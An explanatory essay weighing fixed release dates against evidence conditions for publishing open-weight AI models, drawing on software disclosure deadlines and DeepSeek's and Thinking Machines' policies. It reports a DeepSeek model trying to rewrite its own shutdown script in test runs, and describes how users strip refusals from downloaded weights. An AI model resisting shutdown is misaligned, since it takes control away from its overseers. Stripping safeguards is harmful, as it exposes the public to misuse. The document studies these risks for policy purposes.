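# Fixed Dates or Evidence Conditions for Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

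## Open-weight releases, release rules and disclosure deadlines

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released open-weight models. Some developers have promised to release a model's weights on a set date, while others have promised to release them only once tests have met stated conditions.

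Software security has had a similar dispute for decades. People who find a flaw in a company's software disagree over whether to publish it after a fixed number of days or wait until the company has fixed it. The dispute has produced data on how companies behave with and without a deadline, which no one yet has for AI releases.

### Weights and hosted access

Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They type into a website or an app, or their software calls the model through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers compute the answer. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the developer keeps the weights. It can watch how people use the model, change it at any time, and cut off one customer or all of them.

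An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers call a release open while withholding the training data and code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts matter less for risk, because the weights are enough to adapt a model to a new purpose. Licences also do little to prevent such adaptation. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's licence forbade it.

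Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. As a middle ground between releasing a model's weights and withholding them, a developer can let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. The American company Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness at lower risk than release, because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this claim, and hosted fine-tuning does not let customers keep their data in-house or become independent of the supplier.

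### What a developer gives up on release

Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but people who already had it could have kept using and sharing it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in support of open weights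 whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its users, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, and Anthropic disabled both for every user, Fortune (2026) reported. About two weeks later, it restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to a second Fortune (2026) report. No government order could have disabled a model for every user if its weights were already on thousands of private machines.

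Users who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this behavior depends on the weights, which users can change. Researchers have found that refusal can depend on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which a user can delete, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose safeguards were deliberately removed, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss alone. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning without noticing.

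Such methods are often unnecessary. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, gave hacking tasks to recent Chinese open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a different approach, and a more durable one where it works. Several teams have reduced what their models know about biological weapons this way. But Casper and colleagues also cite an attempt at filtering for gpt-oss that had no useful effect, and they doubt that the method suits skills such as hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing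 them onerous.

The third loss is of protections that sit outside the weights. A company that hosts a model usually has filters that screen requests and answers, and staff and software that look for abuse and close accounts. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing one of its hosted models. It argued that it could often reduce risks found after launch in ways that releasing the weights would have ruled out. Someone who downloads a model gets none of these protections unless they build them themselves. Even when a developer publishes its filters with the weights, a user can leave them switched off.

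ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of test runs without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. This is a second-hand report of one behaviour in one model, and the ratio will not carry over to other risks. But it shows that a reassuring test of a hosted service can mislead about the underlying weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December 2026, requires every model the company intends to open to be tested without server-side guardrails, because those guardrails do not ship with the weights.

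The timing of an open-weight release matters so much because the developer can end a delay at any time but can never reverse a release. It therefore has to learn what could go wrong before releasing the model, whereas the developer of a hosted model can launch, learn from what goes wrong and correct it.

### What open weights are good for

Delaying a release also has drawbacks, because open weights are useful. A hospital or a ministry can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so that no records leave the building, and can adapt the model to its own work. Open-weight models are also often cheaper to use, for attackers as well as for legitimate users. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

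Users of open weights also depend less on one company. A provider can alter or retire a hosted model whenever it likes, and a government can force it to. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers in every country lost access in one evening through no fault of their own. An organisation running a model from its own copy of the weights would have been able to continue. The Nvidia letter emphasises this independence, along with the competition and lower prices its signatories expect to follow. Many of them sell chips, computing or open models and would profit from wider use, which is a reason to check their argument but does not refute it.

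Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal activity and retrain it to see what it is capable of at worst, whereas they can only send questions to a hosted model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its day. Researchers discovered that refusals are shallow by studying open-weight models, so part of the case for caution about releases rests on research that earlier releases made possible.

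People disagree more sharply over whether openness makes society safer on balance. The Nvidia letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have, and that many people inspecting open models will find and fix more faults. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic, which sells hosted access, accepted that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, widen access and give customers more control, but it rejected the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Its main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. Anthropic proposed testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release and basing the release decision on the results.

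### Three rules for choosing the moment

A **fixed release date** is a commitment to publish weights on or by a stated day, whatever testing finds. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI came close to this in July 2026. It unveiled its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service mid-month. It said it planned to release the weights by the 27th, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) page showed a public countdown, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the weights appeared on the promised day.

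A **fixed lag** is a commitment to publish weights a set time after the model first became available as a hosted service. This gives a known period of supervised use in which faults may surface and defenders can prepare. How much defenders gain depends partly on how soon an equally capable open model would have arrived anyway, which UK AISI put at four to seven months for hacking skills. Clear examples are hard to find. The nearest is a pledge by Elon Musk, whose company xAI released the weights of its Grok 2.5 model in August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes him as writing that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", counted from the day of his post rather than from Grok 3's launch as a service. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reports the pledge as "within the next six months", which is firmer than what Musk wrote.

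An **evidence condition** is a stated test result or risk finding that a developer must reach before publishing weights. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes one. The company sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek may release a model that matches the world's leading systems in one of these areas only if an assessment shows a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines. Models weaker than the best open-weight model already available face a much lighter check. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not determine its tier.

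Release conditions vary widely in strictness. When Thinking Machines previewed a small model called Inkling-Small, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights would come out "after testing". Taken literally, that condition is met once any test is completed, even if the results are alarming. The company's later framework is stricter because it would widen access only when the evidence supports doing so, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step. DeepSeek's "sufficient" margin leaves similar room for judgement, and the company's own ethics committee decides what is sufficient. Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard when they surveyed the field in July 2025, and they warned that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to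 release.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a product could publish it at once, which would alert both users and attackers, or tell only the vendor (the company that makes the product) and hope it fixes the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known timetables for this.

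Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch after the team reports a flaw. If the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch's release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. For example, if the patch comes out on day 47, Project Zero publishes on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details then.

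A vendor that will miss the 90-day deadline but can deliver a fix by day 104 may ask for a grace period of up to 14 days, and the details are then published on day 120. If Project Zero has evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline shrinks to 7 days and the grace period to 3. Project Zero and the vendor can also agree to publish early. Installation usually continues long after the details are published, because many users update late and many products contain other companies' code. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation, or its adoption in those dependent products.

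Finders set deadlines because a vendor can put off fixing a flaw as long as it stays secret. The vendor bears the cost of writing and testing a patch, while most of the harm from an unpatched flaw falls on users, who do not know it exists. During the delay, somebody else may find the same flaw, and an attacker who does will not announce it. The finder has no authority over the vendor, so the only leverage is the threat to publish, which works only if the vendor believes the finder will go through with it.

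Vendors most fear reaching day 90 without a patch, because publication then gives attackers a description of a flaw that users cannot yet fix. Even vendors that can meet the deadline have reason to dislike it, since a small correction to one website gets the same 90 days as a fix that dozens of phone makers must each test on their own devices. A vendor in a hurry may ship a patch that breaks something else or fixes only part of the flaw. Researchers have measured some of what is needed to judge whether deadlines speed up patching enough to justify these drawbacks.

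Thinking Machines likens early access for defenders to the private window in which vendors patch a flaw before it goes public. But a disclosure deadline limits the time for repair, while a release date limits the time for evaluation. An outsider imposes a disclosure deadline on a vendor that might otherwise stall, and a vendor that misses it can still ship the patch a week later. A developer normally sets its own release date and, when the day comes, releases the weights with whatever testers have found by then. Later corrections don't reach the copies people have already downloaded. Evidence that vendors patch faster under a deadline therefore doesn't yet show that developers test better under one. The security record can help decide whether fixed release dates discipline developers or cut safety evaluation short, but only once these differences are taken into account.

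## The case for fixed release dates

The argument for a fixed release date is that it limits how long a developer can delay. A developer that promises to publish weights "when testing is finished" decides for itself when that is, and it can always find another test to run. People in security have worked out this argument in detail for disclosing software flaws, but hardly anyone has done so for releasing model weights.

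### Launch days, lags and succession rules

The simplest kind of fixed timing is an announced launch day, usually not far off. Moonshot's promise to release the weights of Kimi K3 covered the eleven days between hosted access and release, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the tradeoffs of withholding weights. By then, a developer has normally trained the model and knows most of what its tests will show. The promise covers only that model and doesn't commit the developer to anything for the next one.

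A fixed lag can apply to every model a developer makes, including models it has not yet trained. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and says this has been true for several years. Unlike a fixed lag, this existing market gap results from competition, and nobody has promised to keep it.

Under a succession rule, the developer opens its old model once the replacement is ready. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* reports that Musk planned to open each xAI model after the company completed the next one. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) says instead that xAI opens the previous generation after newer versions stabilise. Such a rule costs the developer little, because it still charges for its best model and gives away only one that customers are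 about to abandon. It also tends to limit the added risk, since a better hosted model exists by then and rivals may have published something comparable. However, the rule sets no date. The developer judges when the successor is stable, and the old model stays closed if the successor is late.

### Who argues for dates

Moonshot and xAI announced timings only for their own models. The nearest thing to a general argument for fixed dates comes from Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian, in *Position* (2025). They want the law to require any laboratory that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to publish the weights of a small "analog" within one to three months of deployment. The analog would be 0.5% to 5% of the large model's size, and the laboratory would train it on the same data and then teach it to imitate the large model. They estimate that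 an analog with eight billion parameters would cost about $93,000. Regulators could fine a laboratory that missed the window or suspend its future releases. But the large model would stay closed, and the analog's release date would still be conditional, because the laboratory would first have to complete a security evaluation of it.

The July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, does not propose a release date, lag or timetable either. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft shepherded the letter, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. It asks American policymakers to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also supports red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and protections tied to demonstrated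 harms. Companies could sign it without promising to open any models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI joined although both offer mostly closed models. The letter therefore shows wide support for keeping open weights legal but gives little guidance on when companies should publish them. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later.

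Individual advocates of open weights also do not propose a fixed release date. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of harm, but it accepts that developers could be required to obtain outside evaluations before release and document their decision. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the American government to offer tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet stated performance and safety criteria, so the reward would depend on an evidence condition.

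Nobody appears to have defended an unconditional release date in print. This section reconstructs the case for one, mostly from the reasons Google and Project Zero have given over the years for setting deadlines for software vendors.

### Preventing indefinite delay

Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) criticized vendors for invoking "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools. It proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for critical flaws in widely used software. In an update that September, Google explained that it had based the limit on how long a dangerous flaw could stay secret before users were better off knowing, so that they could switch off a service or restrict access to it. Google said it did not intend the limit as a punishment.

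Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019) gives a similar history. Its researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Dark Reading's *Researchers Throw Down Vulnerability-Disclosure Gauntlet* quotes the complaint that vendors given as much time as they needed "took more time than they needed" and faced no repercussions. These accounts all come from people who report flaws and want them fixed. Microsoft disagreed at the time, arguing that no single time frame suits every flaw. Still, the complaint fits the incentives that secrecy gives a vendor.

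A developer deciding whether to publish weights has similar reasons to wait. Testing has no natural end, because users can always retrain a model or connect it to new tools in ways the testers did not try. The developer gets the blame for any harm if it releases too early, while waiting hurts scattered people who would have used the model. The developer also earns more from a hosted model while nobody else can host it.

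There is some evidence for this worry. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, over concerns that included spam and offensive output, and published the weights 264 days after announcing the model. RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026) argues that later developers kept their models closed partly to create a scarcity they could sell, and not only for safety. Meta once promoted open models as a way to control its own destiny, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems, as AI Frontiers recounts. Outsiders cannot tell how much of such a decision is about safety and how much is about money, but they would not need to if the release date were binding.

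*Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay by a supporter of open weights, predicts that today's open developers would stop releasing weights or cut back if withholding them became more valuable. The author doubts that a Chinese laboratory would publish a model that beat Claude or GPT. The essay looks for a remedy in business models that benefit from openness, such as those of chip makers, which sell more hardware when more people run their own models. An advance promise to release weights is another possible remedy, because a developer can make one while it is still behind and has little to lose by being open.

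*Thoughts on open source AI*, an essay that applies coordinated disclosure to model weights, shows how a release could be delayed indefinitely without a deadline. Under its plan, evaluators identify the new harms a model would enable and tell the people who could defend against them. The developer is not allowed to set a deadline and may publish the weights only once society can withstand those harms, even if that takes a decade. The author, who endorses the plan only about halfway, concedes that other parties "could drag their feet forever" and suggests that governments fine them. A commenter replied that nobody would have an incentive to build the defences or certify that they were ready, and expected neither to happen.

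A deadline is easier to defend when enforcing it does little damage, and Project Zero argues that this is true of its own deadlines. Its reports usually describe one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and an attacker skilled enough to find the others could probably have managed without the report. To make the same argument for model weights, supporters of fixed release dates have to show that a model adds little to what people can already download. That is plausible for an old model released under a succession rule, but much less so for a leading model.

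### One rule for everyone

In 2010 Google expected its researchers to set each deadline according to how hard the flaw was to fix. Its Project Zero team later used a fixed 90-day deadline, which Google extended to the rest of the company in 2015. Google promised then to treat all vendors "strictly equally", including its own Chrome and Android teams, but reserved the right to move a deadline in extreme circumstances.

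Willis (2020), a member of Project Zero, argued that vendors can easily understand a simple rule and that a small team can apply it to a great many reports. Applying deadlines "without fear or favour" also shows that the team means what it says and gives no vendor preferential treatment. Willis added that individual researchers had judged when a flaw counted as fixed, and that some vendors found these judgements unpredictable, especially when they dealt with several researchers at once. For 2020 the team therefore tried publishing automatically on day 90 unless both sides agreed on an earlier day. By mid-2025, Google had extended Project Zero's deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

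Deciding on weight releases case by case could lead to much more bargaining. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, cites a report of a June 2026 meeting about an American framework for frontier models. At the meeting, a representative of Reflection AI, a developer that had not yet launched a public model, argued for exempting open models on the basis of their capabilities. Lambert fears that the government will ban strong open models or delay them "indefinitely". He expects reviews to take longer for open models than for closed ones, partly because the companies selling closed models lobby more effectively. Those companies would have less to lobby for if the same lag applied to everyone.

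But a developer that sets a release date for its own model does not bind other developers. To make release timing fair between companies, a government or an industry body would have to set a common lag, as Upadhyay and colleagues propose for their small models. A single company could still get part of the benefit by using the same lag for all its models, so that the team behind a profitable model could not ask for an exception.

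### Checking whether a developer kept its word

Anyone can see whether a developer has met a date. Project Zero makes its deadlines easy to check. Its public tracker labels reports whose deadline passed without a fix and those that needed the grace period. In a trial that began in 2025, the team announces each flaw report within a week and gives the date its 90-day deadline ends. It also lists every exception it has made.

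An evidence condition is harder for outsiders to check than a date. A developer that promises to release the weights once the risk is "sufficiently" low could tighten its standard because the model is selling well, or loosen it because a competitor is about to launch. Outsiders would need the original threshold, the test results and the methods behind them to notice the change. A developer that published all three would remove much of the date's advantage, so that advantage is greatest where testing is private.

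*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were released, and when particular groups could actually run it. This record would let anyone work out a developer's usual lag and notice if it grew. The paper's sample also shows that there is seldom a promise to check, since the weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were all released on the day the models were announced.

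A developer can also meet a date and still disappoint people. When Musk promised to open Grok 2, TechRadar noted that xAI had not made clear how much it would hold back. Deccan Chronicle quotes an engineer who found "anti-competitive terms" in the licence for Grok 2.5. A developer could also publish a smaller version than people expected, or promise a model in "about" six months and later argue over what "about" meant. For outsiders to hold a developer to its promise, the promise would have to name the model, the licence and the day.

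### Planning and finishing the work

A known date lets other people prepare. Outside testers can book staff and computing time, and security teams can decide which systems to repair first. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers" instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. A Lawfare article describes such a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, during which society can build its defences. The article adds that buffers also delay the benefits. With a fixed lag, defenders would know how long they had, and that delay would be limited.

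Companies that build on open models need notice too. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and few organisations can arrange those at short notice. Project Zero's experience suggests that small scheduling details matter. One of its deadlines fell two days before a vendor's monthly patch release, and such cases led to the 14-day grace period. Google also moves deadlines that fall on a weekend or an American public holiday to the next working day.

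Deadlines can also change what gets done first. Project Zero understands that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those that came without a deadline. In an AI company, preparing an open release competes with the next product for staff and computing power. Once managers have announced a release date, they have a reason to assign people to evaluation, documentation and safeguards.

This argument is weaker for weights than for patches, because a developer can release weights on time with the evaluation half done. A fixed date speeds up testing only if something else makes testing necessary, as the security evaluation required by Upadhyay and colleagues does. A developer might also test more carefully because it knows that outsiders will soon examine the weights and publish what they find.

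### Dates chosen for marketing

Critics can object that a developer picks its date to suit its business. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that releasing the weights would let the company use computing capacity that others had built. An early release therefore made commercial sense whatever the state of the safety tests. TechRadar similarly wrote that xAI could keep its newest product exclusive while the old one earned it goodwill and free work from independent developers.

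Defenders of dates can accept all this and reply that a promise made for selfish reasons still binds the company. Customers and hosting companies plan around it, and journalists remember it. In February 2026, about six months after Musk pledged to open Grok 3, someone publicly asked him whether it would happen, and he answered "Yes", TechBriefly reported. General praise for openness is easier to abandon because it sets no deadline for the company to miss. Meta suggested in 2025 that it might keep its future models closed, and still signed the industry letter in 2026.

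Reputation is a weaker form of enforcement than Project Zero's, though, because a software vendor cannot stop Project Zero from publishing, while a developer that breaks its own release date faces only complaints. Those complaints may be much the same whether the developer has discovered a serious danger or has decided the model is too valuable to give away.

How much a promise binds a developer depends largely on when the developer makes it. Announcing a launch day two weeks ahead binds the developer very little, because it already knows the test results and has a good idea of the sales. Promising a fixed lag for models it has not yet trained binds it far more, but also commits it to publishing models whose dangers nobody can yet assess.

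## The case for releasing only when evidence supports it

A developer that ties a release to evidence decides after seeing the test results. If they are reassuring, it can publish the weights the same day. Otherwise, it can keep the model on its own servers, try to fix it and test again. A developer bound by a date has to publish whatever the results. The freedom to wait matters most for decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights.

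### The option value of waiting

Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for the benefit of being able to decide later. As a made-up example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a safe model does 10 units of good, and releasing a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. Releasing today is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units on average. Now suppose the developer waits for a test that always distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, and the delay reduces the benefit of releasing a safe model to 9 units. Releasing only if the model is safe is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units on average.

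Real tests miss things. If a test never raises a false alarm, waiting for it pays when

d × p × L > (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the harm a dangerous model would do, d is the share of dangerous models the test catches, and c is the cost of the delay. In the example, a test that catches only one dangerous model in five is still worth waiting for. But if just 1% of such models were dangerous, even a perfect test would not justify the delay. The argument for waiting therefore depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and it is weak for a model that resembles many others already in use.

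Most of the value of waiting for evidence would disappear if a release were reversible. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) describes AI companies as making frequent, cheap patches that are easy to reverse, and rarer, more expensive changes, such as a new base model, that are harder to reverse. The paper does not discuss open weights, but publishing them is harder to reverse than either kind of change.

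Uncertainty also raises the value of waiting. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) applies a standard formula to a company that can launch a product at cost I. The company should wait until the product's value reaches V* = β/(β − 1) × I. β is always above 1 and shrinks as the product's value becomes less predictable, which raises V*. If the interest rate and the income lost by waiting are both 5% a year, V* is 2.5 times the product's cost when its value fluctuates by 30% a year, and about 1.4 times when it fluctuates by 10%. The formula includes only the company's own money. It also assumes that news about the product's value arrives by itself, but a developer learns little about a model's dangers by waiting unless somebody tests it.

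Sometimes waiting does lasting damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of climate policy, where governments that wait for better science keep adding carbon dioxide that stays in the air for centuries. Waiting can be the best choice if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but not if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near.

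*Who Does Withholding Delay?* makes a related objection about weights, that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may find a substitute sooner than a small company defending its network. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After one year, 61% of those attackers would have one but only 50% of the defenders, so withholding the model would still be holding back a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

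The paper assumes these rates and does not conclude that developers should release. Each of the four policies it compares, from hosted access to nearly unrestricted weights, comes out best under some assumptions. Casual attackers often have no other way to get the capability, so they gain almost all of it from a release. The paper recommends that anyone reviewing a release estimate how soon each group would find a substitute. A developer could make that estimate part of an evidence condition.

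### Thinking Machines' two questions

The July 2026 framework from Thinking Machines covers whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. To assess safety, testers examine which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible those abilities are, and what happens once someone removes the guardrails. The ecosystem consists of the people and organisations that would have to cope with the release. They are better prepared if they can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and if researchers have built defensive tools that use AI.

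A model that is too risky to release openly today may become acceptable once defenders have caught up, even if nobody has altered it. A company that holds a model back can therefore revisit the decision later.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, and each stage has a purpose:

- Defenders get early hosted access, so that they can find weaknesses and patch them.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build tools that detect or block attacks.
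- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings and measure what it could do at worst.
- The public gets monitored access, which reveals how people try to misuse the model while the company can still intervene.

Under the framework, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and the stages need not end with open weights. The framework says that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It also says the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. But it sets no time limit for any stage, and it leaves for later the "stop conditions" that would pause the process.

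### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The company had already made one release decision on this basis, for its Inkling and Inkling-Small models. It ran three kinds of test.

Its own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge. They asked directly for harmful content and tested misuse in settings where the model could operate other software. They also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

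Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage, and signs that the model detected that it was being tested. None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allow. Where safeguards were relevant, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

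In the third test, adversarial fine-tuning, the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. The retrained versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This is much more than the "after testing" the company had promised for Inkling-Small, but outsiders can verify little of it from the framework. The document gives no scores or pass marks, and it includes the outside testers' findings only as summarized by the company. The fine-tuning removed the models' refusals, but the company does not describe trying to teach them new dangerous skills, as a determined attacker might. The decision to release was also fairly easy because, according to the company, neither model is among the most capable and people could already download models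 at least as strong in the dangerous areas. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier.

### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy treats hosted service and open weights as separate channels, and ChinaTechNews reports that each needs its own approval. DeepSeek could therefore launch a model on its website without ever publishing the weights.

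Before a release, evaluators test the model in each of the policy's four risk areas, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control. 赵 (2026) reports in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that they answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the release channel reduce the risk enough. For open weights, they cannot count the company's server-side guardrails among those protections.

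DeepSeek assigns the tiers by comparing the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment, including tests without server-side guardrails |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict protective measures, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
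| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

A model that reaches L3 in one area faces the strictest rule even if it is unremarkable in the other three. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers protective measures that still work after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx.

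The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports five of them across the four areas. Each describes a risk by where the model operates, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities make the harm possible. For every harm it identifies, DeepSeek records the severity and likelihood, how uncertain those estimates are, and what the model would add to the danger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not go ahead, and can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

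The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. Each model card, the document DeepSeek publishes alongside a model, must name the risks assessed, summarise the results and give the company's reasons for releasing the model.

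It is unclear whether this policy still stands. DeepSeek published it on the evening of 3 December, and 观察者网 reported the next day that the document had disappeared from the company's website. The site relied on copies that users had saved. By 5 December, DeepSeek had given no public explanation, and no news outlet had reported the document's return. ChinaTechNews still described it as company policy that day and did not mention the removal. DeepSeek may have abandoned the policy, or it may be revising it or have only moved the file.

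### Access in proportion to demonstrated safety

Thinking Machines and DeepSeek each wrote rules for their own models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose an industry-wide system in which developers may open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. Government safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish their testing methods. Specialists in fields such as biosecurity would help the institutes decide which threats to test for.

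Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only researchers with verified credentials download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way and require users to guard against leaks. Other researchers could run experiments in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use the model without obtaining its weights.

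Vetted downloads are riskier for weights than the comparison suggests, because a single leaked copy would make the restricted weights available to everyone. A sandbox avoids this risk but gives researchers less freedom. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They also expect the tiers to change as safeguards and methods for tracing models improve.

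The proposal depends on institutions that were not ready when it was written in July 2025. It describes formal international standards as too slow for AI and notes that national safety institutes had different priorities. Until such bodies agree on thresholds, a developer following the proposal has to choose its own.

### Baselines that rise with every release

Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both judge a new model largely by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download. Each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose a developer may publish any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the strongest open one. Ten successive releases at that limit would make the strongest open model 63% more dangerous than at the start.

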